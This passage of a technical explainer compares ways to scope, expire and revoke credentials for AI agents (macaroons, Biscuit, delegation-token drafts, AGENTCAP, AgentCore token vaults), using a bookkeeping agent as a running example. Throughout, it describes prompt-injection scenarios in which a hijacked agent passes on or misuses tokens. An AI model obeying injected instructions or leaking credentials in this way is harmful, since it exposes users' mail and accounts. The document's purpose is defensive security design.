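3. It compares the result with the signature in the token, and rejects the request if they differ.
4. It checks every caveat against the request and its own clock, and rejects the request if any caveat fails.

| What the second agent tries | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read a message | 12:00 | Accepted |
| Delete a message | 12:00 | Rejected, because the token is read-only |
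| Read a message | 12:20 | Rejected, because it is after 12:15 |
| Add "time < 20:00", then read a message | 12:20 | Rejected, because it is after 12:15 |
| Delete "time < 12:15" from the text, then read a message | 12:20 | Rejected, because the signature doesn't match |

The second agent can add "time < 20:00" and produce a correct signature, but the 12:15 caveat still has to hold. A macaroon with several time limits therefore expires at the earliest one. Madden (2024) describes the same rule for OAuth tokens in macaroon form. A service that checks such a token with the issuer gets the earliest expiry time, whether it is the original or one added by a holder.

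### Choosing the expiry at the handover

An issuer usually has to choose a token's expiry time before the work starts. With macaroons, it can choose a late expiry, and each holder can set an earlier one when passing the token on, since by then it may know more about the job. In a test application by Birgisson and colleagues, a storage service gave a file-sharing website a macaroon valid for a year. The website gave a user's browser one valid for 15 minutes, and the browser gave an image editor one valid for two seconds. They note that with OAuth, the editor might in practice get access to all the user's photos for an hour or more. Adding a caveat (a restriction such as an earlier expiry) took about 55 microseconds in Python, so a harness could easily make a new macaroon for every request.

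Narrowing also means that the second agent can't renew its own access. When its macaroon expires at 12:15, it has to go back to the first agent, which still has the original and can make another copy at any time before 18:00. If Ana's colleague shuts the first agent down at noon, the second loses access to the mailbox 15 minutes later. With a shared OAuth refresh token, the second agent could have kept renewing its access until the grant ended.

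However, this works only if the first agent's harness narrows the token. A prompt injection might cause the agent to pass on the original token, which would let the second agent delete mail until 18:00. The mail server should therefore add any essential limits itself before it issues the macaroon.

A macaroon permits everything its caveats don't exclude, which can be a problem when a service adds new operations. Suppose the mail server adds a feature at eleven for forwarding all new mail to another address. The first agent's macaroon has no caveat about operations, so it would permit forwarding too. Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a service allow a new operation only for macaroons it issues after the change.

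### A fresh proof from another service

The mail server can check the time and the operation, but it has no record of whether the invoices are finished. A third-party caveat delegates such a check to another service. The mail server then accepts the macaroon only with a discharge, that service's proof that the condition holds.

Suppose Ana's company runs a task service that records which jobs are open. At 9:00, before the agent gets the mailbox macaroon, the company's software adds a third-party caveat that names the task service.

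1. The software generates a random key, R. It encrypts R together with the condition "invoice job is open", so that only the task service can read them. This encrypted package is the ticket.
2. It encrypts R again, this time under the macaroon's current signature. The mail server can decrypt this copy because it can recompute every signature in the chain.
3. It adds both encrypted packages to the macaroon as a caveat and computes the new signature.
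4. When the agent needs the mailbox, the harness sends the ticket to the task service, which decrypts it and looks up the job.
5. If the job is open, the task service returns a discharge. This is a small macaroon with R as its root key and a caveat of its own, such as "time < 10:05".
6. The harness ties the discharge to the main macaroon by hashing their signatures together, and sends both to the mail server.
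7. The mail server decrypts R, uses it to verify the discharge, and checks the caveats in both macaroons.

Because of the hashing in step 6, a dishonest service that receives the discharge can't use it with a different macaroon. The mail server never contacts the task service and doesn't need to interpret the condition. The task service receives only the ticket. The agent must never receive the macaroon as it was before step 3, because that version works without a discharge.

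### Renewal by discharge

The main macaroon lasts until 18:00, but it works only with a current discharge. If each discharge lasts five minutes, the six-hour job needs 72 of them, and the harness can collect them all without involving Ana. The task service, rather than whoever holds the macaroon, now controls renewal and can end the agent's access by not issuing the next discharge.

If Ana's colleague closes the job at 11:00, the agent loses access to the mailbox by 11:05. If the job finishes at 3:00 and somebody marks it as done, the macaroon stops working by 3:05, almost three hours before it expires. But the task service can check only its own records, so it keeps issuing discharges after a prompt injection.

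A thief who copies the macaroon also gets the ticket and can send it to the task service. The task service therefore has to check who is asking, for example by requiring the harness's SPIFFE certificate. If it checks only whether the job is open, anyone with the macaroon can renew it.

Birgisson and colleagues also suggest using a discharge as a revocation check. In their example, a browser has hundreds of macaroons for images at one service, and a single short-lived discharge covers all of them. This could save an agent many requests, but sharing a discharge between services is risky because every service that verifies it learns R. If Ana's mailbox and cloud storage belonged to different companies and used the same caveat, either company could forge discharges that the other would accept. To use a forged discharge, the company would still need the agent's main macaroon for the other service.

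The task service can answer immediately, but some checks need a person. Fly.io, a company that hosts applications, published its own rules for requesting discharges in *Third Party Discharge Protocol* (2024). They let a service issue a discharge at once, send the user to a web page, or email the user a link and tell the program to check back later. If the user refuses, the program may get the error "user rejected approval". The sample code issues discharges that last one minute.

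### Root keys, clocks and caveat languages

A service needs the root key to verify a macaroon, and anyone with the root key can also make macaroons with no caveats. A mail company with 50 servers would have to trust all 50 with the power to issue macaroons, or have them send each macaroon to a protected service that keeps the keys.

A macaroon with only time and operation caveats is still a bearer token, so a thief who copies the second agent's macaroon at noon can read the mail until 12:15. Another caveat can limit this by requiring the sender to prove it holds a private key, as with key-bound tokens, or by requiring requests to come from a specific network address.

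A time caveat also depends on the checking service's clock. If the mail server's clock is four minutes slow, the second agent's macaroon works until 12:19. Clock errors matter more with short-lived discharges. If the mail server's clock is six minutes ahead of the task service's, every five-minute discharge has expired by the time it arrives.

There is no standard way to write a caveat, which Madden lists as a reason not to use macaroons. In one macaroon library on docs.rs, a caveat is just a string, and each service can supply its own code to interpret it. If the first agent writes "time < 12:15" and the mail server can parse only "expires = 12:15", the server should reject the token, which is safe but leaves the second agent without access. An agent may need to write expiry times differently for each service it uses.

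*API Tokens* (2021), a survey by Thomas Ptacek of Fly.io, warns that developers can accidentally create caveats that widen a token's authority. Birgisson and colleagues give examples of caveats that set time limits and caveats that restrict a tool's parameters, so *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, is too harsh in describing macaroon caveats as too simple to express either. However, each service does have to write the code that checks these caveats.

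### Fly.io's experience

Two later posts by Ptacek, *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024) and *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), describe how Fly.io uses macaroons. The company's earlier tokens gave users too much power, so it switched to macaroons to let users have narrower tokens. By 2025, he considered Fly.io the largest user of macaroons on the internet.

Fly.io has thousands of servers and didn't want them all to be able to issue tokens. It keeps the root keys, one for each customer organisation, in a small separate service on isolated machines in the US, Europe and Australia. Other servers send macaroons to this service to have their signatures verified, but can check the caveats themselves. They cache each verified macaroon and can then verify any narrower one made from it, so more than 98% of checks never reach the service.

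To revoke a macaroon, Fly.io adds its identifier to a list. This cancels every token derived from it, so Ana's colleague could cut off the second agent at eleven without knowing it exists. The other servers regularly check for revocations and discard the affected tokens. If a server loses contact with the central service for too long, it discards every token it has verified.

A Fly.io user's macaroon normally has a third-party caveat for the company's login service. The macaroon contains the user's permissions, and the discharge proves who is using them, so Ptacek considers the macaroon alone almost safe to email. A Slack bot can also issue a discharge after somebody approves the request in the chat. Fly.io's platform and Slack don't need to be connected for this to work.

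The login caveat is awkward for a program that runs without its user. In *How to create attenuated token with practical validity longer than 10½ min?*, a Fly.io customer wanted to put a narrowed token on a running server, but the token worked for only ten and a half minutes. The customer believed this was because getting a new discharge required their own login credentials, which they didn't want to store on the server. Another user replied that a token for deploying applications, narrowed to one machine, still worked after 90 minutes.

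Fly.io had a similar problem with its own software, which may have to restart a customer's application long after the customer has logged out. Its central service can therefore turn a user's macaroon into a "service token", which has the same caveats except for the login requirement and the expiry time. A holder can't remove these caveats, but the central service can because it has the root key. It does so only for a program that presents a valid login discharge.

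The software that receives a service token can then add a caveat that ties it to one machine. The token no longer expires, so an intruder on that machine can use it until somebody revokes it. But a copy doesn't work elsewhere, and a break-in on one physical server exposes only the tokens used there.

*Operationalizing Macaroons* reports that Fly.io's token system had needed no emergency intervention for more than a year. Customers rarely used their tokens' special features, while Fly.io's own software narrowed tokens far more often. The internal use is probably the better guide for agents, because a harness can add caveats automatically whenever it starts another agent.

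### Biscuit

Biscuit is a token format based on the same idea as macaroons, but it uses public-key signatures instead of keyed hashes. The issuer signs with a private root key, and any service with the matching public key can verify a token without being able to create one. The mail company could safely put the public key on all 50 of its servers.

The Biscuit specification sets out how a holder narrows a token:

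1. The issuer writes the permissions, generates a fresh pair of keys, and signs the permissions together with the new public key. It puts the new private key in the token.
2. To add a restriction, which Biscuit calls a check, the holder generates another pair of keys. It signs the check and the new public key with the private key in the token.
3. The holder replaces the private key in the token with the one it has just generated, and discards the old one.

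The second agent can't remove the 12:15 limit because it would need the private key that the first agent's harness discarded. But a Biscuit is still a bearer token, because anyone who copies it also gets the private key it contains. A holder can "seal" the token by replacing that key with a final signature. Nobody can then narrow the token further, but anyone with a copy can still use it.

Biscuit's developers also wanted a better way to write restrictions. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) says that developers who use macaroons have to design their own system for encoding and testing caveats. Biscuit has a single language for this, based on the logic language Datalog. The second agent's limit would be written "check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-01T12:15:00Z", and the mail server would supply the current time. Services still have to agree on names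 for their resources and operations. In *API Tokens*, Ptacek wonders whether a company has to move nearly all its permission rules into the tokens to get the full benefit.

A Biscuit can also require a statement from an outside service, which could work much like a discharge. The task service would sign a statement that the invoice job is open, with a check that fails after five minutes. The harness would attach this statement to the agent's token. Five minutes later, it would attach a new statement to the original token. Each statement works with only one token, so a thief can't move it to another.

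According to *Crate biscuit_auth*, a Biscuit library's documentation on docs.rs, revocation needs a separate system. Even a server that can verify tokens by itself therefore needs an up-to-date list of cancelled ones. Each addition to a token has its own identifier, so Ana's colleague could cancel the second agent's copy while the first agent kept working.

Birgisson and colleagues considered a public-key version of macaroons in 2014 but worried about its speed. In their measurements, generating an RSA key pair took 54 milliseconds, while computing a keyed hash took about three microseconds. Biscuit uses newer signature schemes whose keys are much faster to generate.

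The Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Biscuit* activity page lists 317 code changes by 19 people in about a year to November 2026, but the foundation still classes the project as "incubating". *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a draft token format for AI agents, uses public-key verification.

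## Tokens that narrow as one agent delegates to another: proposals of 2026

A plain macaroon works for anyone who copies it, and its caveats have no standard wording. Niyikiza's draft, from June 2026, addresses both problems for AI agents. It defines an Attenuating Authorization Token, which lists the tools an agent may call and works only with that agent's private key. The agent can make a narrower token for another agent without contacting the issuer. Tenuo, where Niyikiza works, has written software for the format. The draft is still an individual submission to the IETF and expires on 17 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

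### What the tokens contain

Suppose the company's issuer gives Ana's first agent a 60-minute token at 12:00. At 12:20, the agent hands the invoice folder to a second agent. Each agent has its own key pair.

| | First agent's token | Second agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Signed by | Issuer | First agent |
| Tools | Read messages, save files | Read messages |
| Limits on arguments | Folder is "invoices" or "receipts" | Folder is "invoices" |
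| Depth | 0, with a maximum of 2 | 1, with a maximum of 1 |
| Lifetime | 12:00 to 13:00 | 12:20 to 13:00 |
| Holder's key | First agent's public key | Second agent's public key |
| Parent | None | Hash of the first agent's token |

The depth is the number of handovers since the issuer. The second agent's token is already at its maximum depth, so that agent can't delegate further.

An argument is a value that the agent supplies with a call, such as the folder to read. A token can require an exact value, a number within a range or a value from a list, among other limits. If a token limits any argument of a tool, the server must reject calls to that tool that omit that argument or include one the token doesn't list. An agent that may read invoices therefore can't add a "forward_to" argument that the writer of the limits didn't consider.

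The first agent's harness makes the second token like this:

1. It gets the second agent's public key.
2. It picks tools from its own token and gives each one the same limits or tighter ones.
3. It sets an expiry time no later than its own and raises the depth by one.
4. It adds the second agent's public key and a hash of its own token.
5. It signs the result with its own private key.

The second agent needs a copy of the first agent's token too, because the mail server checks the whole chain:

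1. It verifies the first token's signature with the issuer's public key.
2. It verifies the second token's signature with the public key in the first token, and checks that the second token contains the right hash.
3. It checks that neither token has expired, that the second expires no later than the first, that the depth has gone up by one, and that the tools and limits are no wider.
4. It compares the requested tool and arguments with the second token.
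5. It verifies a proof that the second agent signed for this call. The proof contains the tool's name, the arguments and the time.

The mail server needs only the issuer's public key for this and never contacts the issuer. Niyikiza considers the comparison of limits in step 3 the new part. Automated checks of that comparison found no errors with up to eight limits and eight values, and fuller verification is under way.

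The proof in step 5, like the DPoP proofs that Google Cloud's agents sign, prevents a copied token from being used on its own. Agents' tokens pass through the model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other programs can copy them. A program that also copies a proof can repeat the one call it covers for about a minute, so Niyikiza requires servers to track used proofs for anything that shouldn't happen twice, such as a payment.

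### The parent's expiry is the limit

A child token may not outlive its parent. If the second agent asks for 90 minutes at 12:20, its token would run until 13:50, but the first agent's token expires at 13:00. The latest expiry allowed is therefore:

min(13:00, 12:20 + 90 minutes) = min(13:00, 13:50) = 13:00

The second agent gets 40 minutes. The first agent's harness has to calculate this limit itself because no issuer is involved. If the harness writes a later expiry into the token, such as 13:50, the mail server rejects every call the second agent makes, even one at 12:21. A third agent's token would also have to expire by 13:00, or earlier if the second agent's token did.

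Niyikiza gives no procedure for renewing a token, so the first agent has to request a new one from the issuer. Suppose it does this at 12:50 and the new token lasts until 13:50. The new token's identifier and times differ from the old one's, so its hash does too. The second agent's token still contains the old hash, so the mail server rejects it if the second agent presents it with the new parent token. The second agent loses access at 13:00 unless the first agent makes another token for it.

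If the first agent has ten helpers for the whole six-hour job and renews its own token five times, it has to make 50 replacement tokens, and any helper that has delegated work must replace its children's tokens too. Signing them takes little computation, though, and the rule keeps a renewal of the first agent's access from automatically extending everyone else's. A harness that replaces all the children's tokens automatically gives up that benefit.

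Niyikiza advises making the issuer's token last for the whole task and the final token in the chain last for about one tool call. For Ana's job, the issuer would sign one six-hour token at nine o'clock. The first agent could then make new tokens for the second until three in the afternoon without the issuer knowing. The first agent would both hold the right to refresh the second agent's access and decide whether to use it. If a prompt injection took over the first agent at 10:20, nobody else would check the tokens it made before the second agent used them. The mail server would still enforce the limits in the original token, so the issuer has to choose those limits carefully.

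### Parents that stay valid

Neil, a reviewer on the OAuth working group's mailing list, objected that making a child token leaves the parent token usable. Someone who receives a narrowed macaroon never gets the earlier signature, whereas the second agent receives the first agent's complete token. Neil asked what would stop the second agent from sending that token back to another agent.

The second agent can't make tool calls with the first token alone, because the mail server would require a proof signed with the first agent's private key, which the second agent doesn't have. But Niyikiza doesn't require a proof when agents pass tokens to each other, so an agent that treats a token as evidence of what its sender may do could still be fooled.

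Asor (2026) acknowledges the same problem in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* and relies on short lifetimes, holders' keys and revocation to contain it. This September draft has much the same chain and expiry rule as Niyikiza's, and Asor wants the two drafts to converge. A third draft, Hassan's *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (2026), also requires each link to keep or shorten its parent's expiry.

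Asor's tokens instead list permitted operations, such as "mail.read", and list limits separately. The entry "mail.*" covers every operation whose name starts with "mail.", including any that the mail server adds later. The tokens also have a subject field, which in OAuth normally identifies the person the agent works for. Niyikiza omits this field because a delegating agent could write any name there.

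Asor uses DPoP for the proof, which covers a request's address and method but not the tool's arguments. If a server receives different tool calls at one address and doesn't track used proofs, a thief with the tokens and a fresh proof could change the arguments.

The September draft also doesn't state that a child token's signature must come from its parent's holder, only that every token must have a valid signature. A server that accepted any valid signature would let anyone who saw a parent token make a child of it. Niyikiza's rules prevent this by checking each child against the key in its parent.

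### Cancelling part of a chain

Niyikiza leaves revocation to other specifications, reasoning that a server that checks tokens without contacting anyone can't learn immediately of a cancellation. Asor's tokens can instead refer to a status list, a published list of cancelled tokens that servers download and keep.

Suppose Ana's colleague cancels the first agent's token at 12:30. If the mail server downloads the list of cancelled tokens every five minutes, it may accept the token until 12:35. After that, it rejects both agents' tokens, because a chain fails if any token in it is cancelled. Under Niyikiza's basic rules, both agents would keep their access until 13:00.

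Asor recommends that tokens used for actual work last from seconds to minutes, so that most expire before anyone needs to cancel them. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an IETF draft from July, offers real-time cancellation that also covers everything further down the delegation chain. Asor explains that this approach puts a server in the path of every delegation, so the server can refuse a cancelled agent immediately. But the agents can't work when that server is down.

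### AGENTCAP: a token for each call

A chain of tokens limits an agent to certain actions, but a prompt injection can still control what the agent does within those limits. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tries to catch some of this misuse by checking each tool call before issuing a token for it.

An AGENTCAP token specifies the agent, session, action and resource, along with an expiry time, a maximum number of calls and the purpose the model declared. In the AGENTCAP banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one call.

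The issuer creates the token only if seven conditions hold:

- AGENTCAP hasn't locked the agent out for earlier behaviour.
- The tool is in the catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments come from a trusted source.
- The policy allows the declared purpose for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already has tokens for any required earlier steps, such as checking the balance.
- The new token wouldn't give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions.

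The condition about sensitive arguments provides much of AGENTCAP's protection against prompt injection. If an account number appears only in a supplier's email, AGENTCAP blocks the payment, but if the number is also in the user's instructions, the payment can go ahead. This would be awkward for a bookkeeper like Ana, because a new supplier's account number usually arrives by email. Her company would have to label another source as trusted, such as its own supplier list.

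A separate gateway checks the token just before it forwards the call. The token must have a valid signature, and it must not have expired, been revoked or run out of calls. The right agent must be presenting it, and its action and resource must match the request. An agent can delegate its token within the same session, but the delegated token must cover the same action and resource, and it can't allow more calls or expire later. The gateway checks the chain of delegation back to the token that the issuer signed.

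An agent's behaviour also affects whether it gets its next token, which isn't true of an ordinary OAuth refresh. By default, the trust score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% after each refusal or other suspicious event. Three in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The banking example requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so starting from the default score, an agent would need 79 normal results after a single mistaken refusal before it could send money again.

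### How AGENTCAP performed

Suresh and Gao tested the system on two sets of simulated tasks that contain prompt injections. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, Slack and office work, plus 97 tasks without attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, and they built 51 cases without attacks from its tasks. They ran two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, on identical tasks and attacks with and without AGENTCAP.

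| | Attacks that succeeded, without / with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without / with | Change in tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% / 5.09% | 73.61% / 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% / 0% | 75.68% / 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% / 8.63% | 74.10% / 69.92% | −3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% / 0% | 72.96% / 69.92% | −2.0 points |

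The added delay was small. Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds, verifying one took 80, and verifying a three-level delegation took 151. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AGENTCAP stopped about as many attacks as Progent, a system in which the model writes the policy for each task. AGENTCAP completed 74.88% of the attacked tasks, and Progent completed 59.64%.

These results are strong, but Suresh and Gao wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmarks' own tasks, then froze them before the tests. A company might not have that advantage. Ana's company, for example, couldn't read all of next month's requests before writing its policy. Suresh and Gao also ran each condition only once and didn't test attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it. Some of the attacks that got through used arguments or data fields that the policy hadn't marked. Others aimed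 only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't stop.

Expiry probably contributed little to AGENTCAP's results. In a smaller test with three malicious calls, AGENTCAP blocked all three and let the legitimate work finish. A simpler system, which limited only a token's lifetime and number of calls, accepted eight calls before reaching the call limit.

### What agent frameworks provide

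Developers who want narrow, short-lived tokens mostly have to add them themselves. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) assessed four widely used systems against eight security requirements. The systems were three frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol.

Only one of the four, the Model Context Protocol, met the requirement for short-lived credentials by default. None fully met the requirement that revocation reach services promptly. The protocol gets partial credit for revocation in one of the paper's tables and none in another. The three frameworks met none of the eight requirements, though Dantuluri and Sundi note that none of them claims to be an authorization system.

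The evidence varies by system. It comes from running attack scenarios on LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading the protocol's specification. The protocol's good rating for token lifetimes depends on OAuth, which lets the issuer choose how long a token lasts, so a server that follows the rules can still accept long-lived tokens.

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product that addresses these gaps. They also built a small broker, a service that issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every call. In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked second agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when the first agent passed on its own token. Dantuluri and Sundi chose the figure of 8,100 for the simulation, so the size of the difference doesn't predict much about a real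 company. The useful result is that, with the broker, the hijacked agent's reach depended on its task and not on how many tools the company had.

### Work that outlives its token

The main objection to relying on expiry or revocation, raised by Zhu and Wang, is that queued jobs and derived credentials can outlive the token used to create them.

In the paper's example, a worker program runs jobs under two grants, A and B. A job under grant A puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The controller then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit, so everything appears to have stopped. But the message is still in the queue, and the worker can pick it up and complete the reservation. Shutting down the worker would prevent this but would also stop the legitimate work under grant B.

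Zhu and Wang therefore propose closing every branch under one grant, a state they call root-scoped quiescence. Once a grant reaches this state, nothing that depends on it can cause a new effect, and the controller has a record of every relevant action that services accepted before they closed. Work that grant B fully supports can continue, but only after an explicit switch to B. The shutdown works like this:

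1. The issuer retires grant A and creates no more credentials under it.
2. Each service sets up a fence, a check at the last point before an action takes effect. The fence rejects anything that still depends on grant A.
3. Each service reports what happened to its outstanding work.
4. A coordinator matches every job that one service sent with what the receiving service did with it. Without this step, a job in transit could be missing from both services' reports.
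5. The coordinator declares the grant closed, still active or uncertain. If a service can't supply the evidence, the result is uncertain, however long the coordinator waits.

The tests covered 17 cases on one computer. Several involved the same kind of late job, which a worker had already started when the shutdown began. The job went through in both cases where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one case where it retired the grant without a fence. With a fence, the service rejected the job in both ordinary cases, in one where the system restarted, and in one where a process still had old data. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and caught all 44 deliberately altered records.

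The tests show that the fence, rather than the cancellation, stops the late job. They used no real mail, storage or queue services, so they don't show whether providers of such services could supply the fences and reports the method needs. Many providers would have little reason to do so for one customer's agents.

Limiting the depth of delegation and checking tokens just before use can reduce the problem without the full procedure. Asor suggests a maximum depth of about five, which limits how many times work can be passed down but not how many helpers each agent can have. AGENTCAP's gateway checks a token immediately before the call, so an agent can't hold a call and make it after the token expires.

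A late check helps only if it happens when the job runs. Suppose the second agent submits a large upload at 12:58 with a token that expires at 13:00, and the storage service queues the job and runs it at 13:10. A gateway that checked the token at 12:58 cannot stop it, so the storage service would have to check again at 13:10. That second check would also reject a legitimate upload delayed only by the queue. Someone therefore has to decide, when the agent submits a job, whether the job may finish after the token expires.

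Neither remedy deals with an ordinary API key that the agent created at 12:30. The key isn't part of the chain, and it keeps working until someone finds and disables it. The simplest protection is to let the agent create credentials only when its task requires it.

### Delegating again at intervals

An agent that works for days needs access throughout, but its token doesn't have to last that long. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) bans delegations without an end date and has a controller delegate again at intervals. The system records every renewal. Each permission has its own expiry, so an agent can lose permission to save files but still be able to read mail.

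Suppose a controller at Ana's company gives the second agent a new 15-minute delegation every quarter of an hour from nine until three. If Ana's colleague stops the controller at 11:05, the last delegation is the one from 11:00, so the agent loses access at 11:15. The colleague doesn't have to contact the mail server or find the agent's tokens. A single six-hour delegation would have lasted until three unless a revocation reached the mail server.

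The pattern works only if the controller sometimes refuses to renew the agent's access. If it renews on a timer without checking anything, the agent keeps its access after the invoices are done, and the renewals only add entries to the log. Tallam's design checks every action against the company's policy and the agent's earlier actions, which can stop some misuse between renewals. In tests of its core software, delegated permissions never exceeded the original ones, but Tallam hasn't yet tested the full design with a working agent.

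*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that repeat a task, such as a weekly report. The owner grants a standing delegation that can only be used to create a short-lived delegation for each run. Before each run, a service supplies the current version of the agent's rules. If Ana's company decides on Tuesday to ban access to payroll files, the ban applies to Wednesday's run, and no one has to replace the standing delegation.

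The rule that a child can't expire after its parent applies to the controller too. If Ana's grant to the controller ends at three, the delegation it makes at 2:45 is the last, because any later one would have no valid parent. If the company instead gives the controller a year-long grant, the controller can keep renewing the agent's 15-minute delegations for a year, much like a program with a year-long OAuth refresh token.

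## Token vaults: keeping refresh tokens away from the agent

So far, Ana's harness has kept its own refresh token, and anyone who breaks into the harness can take it. A token vault stores refresh tokens and other long-lived secrets in a separate service and gives the agent only short-lived access. AWS's vault for agents, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity, holds OAuth tokens, API keys, and the secrets that applications use to identify themselves to issuers.

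### One request through AgentCore Identity

Suppose Ana's company runs her agent on AgentCore and her mailbox is with Google. AWS's *Securing AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* traces a similar request, in which an agent schedules a meeting in a user's Google calendar. For Ana's mail, the steps would be:

1. At nine o'clock, Ana signs in to her company's web application. The login service gives the application a login token that identifies her. With AWS's own login service, Cognito, this token lasts 60 minutes by default.
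2. The application sends her instructions and the login token to AgentCore. AgentCore verifies the token's signature and expiry time, then gives the harness a workload access token, which identifies both the agent and Ana.
3. The harness runs the tool that reads mail. The tool's code sends the workload access token to the vault and requests access to her Google mail.
4. The vault has no Google token for this agent and this user, so it returns a link to Google's consent page. Ana opens the link and agrees.
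5. The company's application confirms that the person who agreed is the person who made the request. AgentCore then gets the tokens from Google and stores them under the agent's identity and Ana's.
6. The tool repeats its request, and the vault returns a Google access token. The tool uses this to read the mail.

Later requests skip steps 4 and 5. When the Google access token expires, the vault can use the stored refresh token to get a new access token. If Google didn't supply a refresh token, Ana has to consent again.

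Step 5 guards against a mix-up that AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* describes. If Ana accidentally sent the link to a colleague who approved access, the vault would store tokens for the colleague's mailbox under Ana's name, and her agent could read the colleague's mail. The link works for only ten minutes, so if the agent first needs a service at 10:30, nobody will be there to open it in time.

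According to AWS's *GetResourceOauth2Token*, the vault's reply can contain an access token or a consent link, but it has no field for a refresh token or an expiry time. Without an expiry time, the tool may not detect that a token has expired until Google rejects it.

Ana's login token expires at ten, and AgentCore doesn't accept expired login tokens. If the harness needs a new workload access token at noon, after Ana has left, the application has to supply a current login token. It can get one with the refresh token it received when Ana signed in, so the job may still depend on a refresh token outside the vault.

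The application can avoid this by sending AgentCore a plain user ID instead of a login token. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* warns that AgentCore doesn't check whether the ID belongs to the person making the request. AWS requires a separate permission for this method and recommends login tokens for live systems. In *Per-User Agent Auth*, Hightower says the real danger in AgentCore's design is an unverified ID from the browser. A sales assistant who changed the ID to Ana's could have the agent read Ana's mail.

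### What each component can read

Kasselman and colleagues forbid the language model from accessing the agent's credentials or any that its tools need. The model could use or expose a credential, or a prompt injection could manipulate it into disclosing one. AgentCore's design can follow this rule, as the table shows.

| Secret | Model | Harness | Tool code | AgentCore Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
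| Ana's login token | No | Only if the developer forwards it | Only if the developer forwards it | Yes |
| Workload access token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google access token | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google refresh token | No | No | No | Yes |
| The application's secret for Google | No | No | No | Yes |

The harness and the tool code have the same entries because they normally run as one program. If a developer runs them separately, only the tool code needs the Google access token.

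The entries for the model depend on how developers write the tools. In a code sample from AWS, the tool prints the Google access token where the developer can see it. If a tool returned the token as its result, the harness would pass it to the model. Code that the model writes can also read the token if it runs in the same place as the tool code, as in Anthropic's first design for hosted agents.

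Even when a developer follows the rule, a hijacked model can still call the mail tool and have it use Ana's token. The rule makes it harder to steal the token and use it elsewhere.

### Returning a token or making the call

AgentCore Identity returns an access token to the tool, which then contacts Google directly. Google Cloud's auth manager, the credential store for its agents with SPIFFE identities, works similarly. Google's development kit fetches the token and adds it to the tool's request, according to Google Cloud's *Authenticate using 3-legged OAuth with auth manager*. In both systems, the agent's program briefly holds a token that the outside service accepts.

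A credential-injecting proxy makes the call on the agent's behalf, so the agent never holds the credential. AWS offers this through AgentCore Gateway. JFrog, which makes package management software, uses the gateway to connect agents to its product. The agent's harness sends the tool call to the gateway with a token that identifies the user. The gateway checks this token, gets the right credential from AgentCore Identity, calls the outside service, and returns only the result to the harness.

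Suppose an attacker copies everything in the harness's memory at 10:40, including a one-hour Google token issued at 10:36. The attacker can use the token from another computer until 11:36, and the company's logs won't contain those requests. With a proxy, the attacker would get only the credential for the gateway. Every attempt to use it would go through the gateway, where the company could record or block it. If Ana's colleague cut off the agent there at 11:00, its next call would fail.

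A proxy also handles the contents of every message the agent reads, so the company has to trust it with the mail as well as the tokens. If the proxy goes down, the agent stops immediately, whereas an agent that already has a Google token can keep working until the token expires. Depending on a proxy is probably worth it for a mailbox, which may contain login codes for other services, but is harder to justify for a token that can only read a public calendar.

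### Exchanging one token for another

Ana's company might have 20 internal services, and she won't want to visit 20 consent pages. With token exchange, a program sends an issuer one token and gets back another for a different service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced support for this on 30 April. The new token has narrower permissions, works for one service, and identifies both the user and the agent.

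AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* gives the example of an employee, Sarah, who asks an agent for a summary of her benefits. AgentCore exchanges her login token for one that the company's HR application accepts. The application enforces its usual rules and returns only Sarah's data. She doesn't have to sign in again, and the developer doesn't write any code for the exchange.

The outside service has to be set up to recognise the user. In AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an administrator sets up Salesforce by registering the company's login service, installing code that handles the token exchange, and adding each user's login ID to their Salesforce account. Salesforce then applies its sharing rules to every request. If a prompt injection leads the agent to request another department's records, the request returns nothing because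 the user's token doesn't cover them. For records in AWS's database, the agent exchanges the user's signed login statement for a 15-minute role session limited to the user's department.

Exchange also means fewer refresh tokens in the vault. If AgentCore can exchange Ana's login token whenever she makes a request, it doesn't need to store a refresh token for each service she uses. But her login token must still be valid. AWS recommends exchange for interactive work that a signed-in user starts, and client credentials, which belong to the agent itself, for scheduled jobs. With exchange alone, Ana's agent would stop being able to get new tokens soon after ten unless the application renewed her login. That limit is useful for a quick question about benefits, but it would stop the invoice job with most of the work unfinished.

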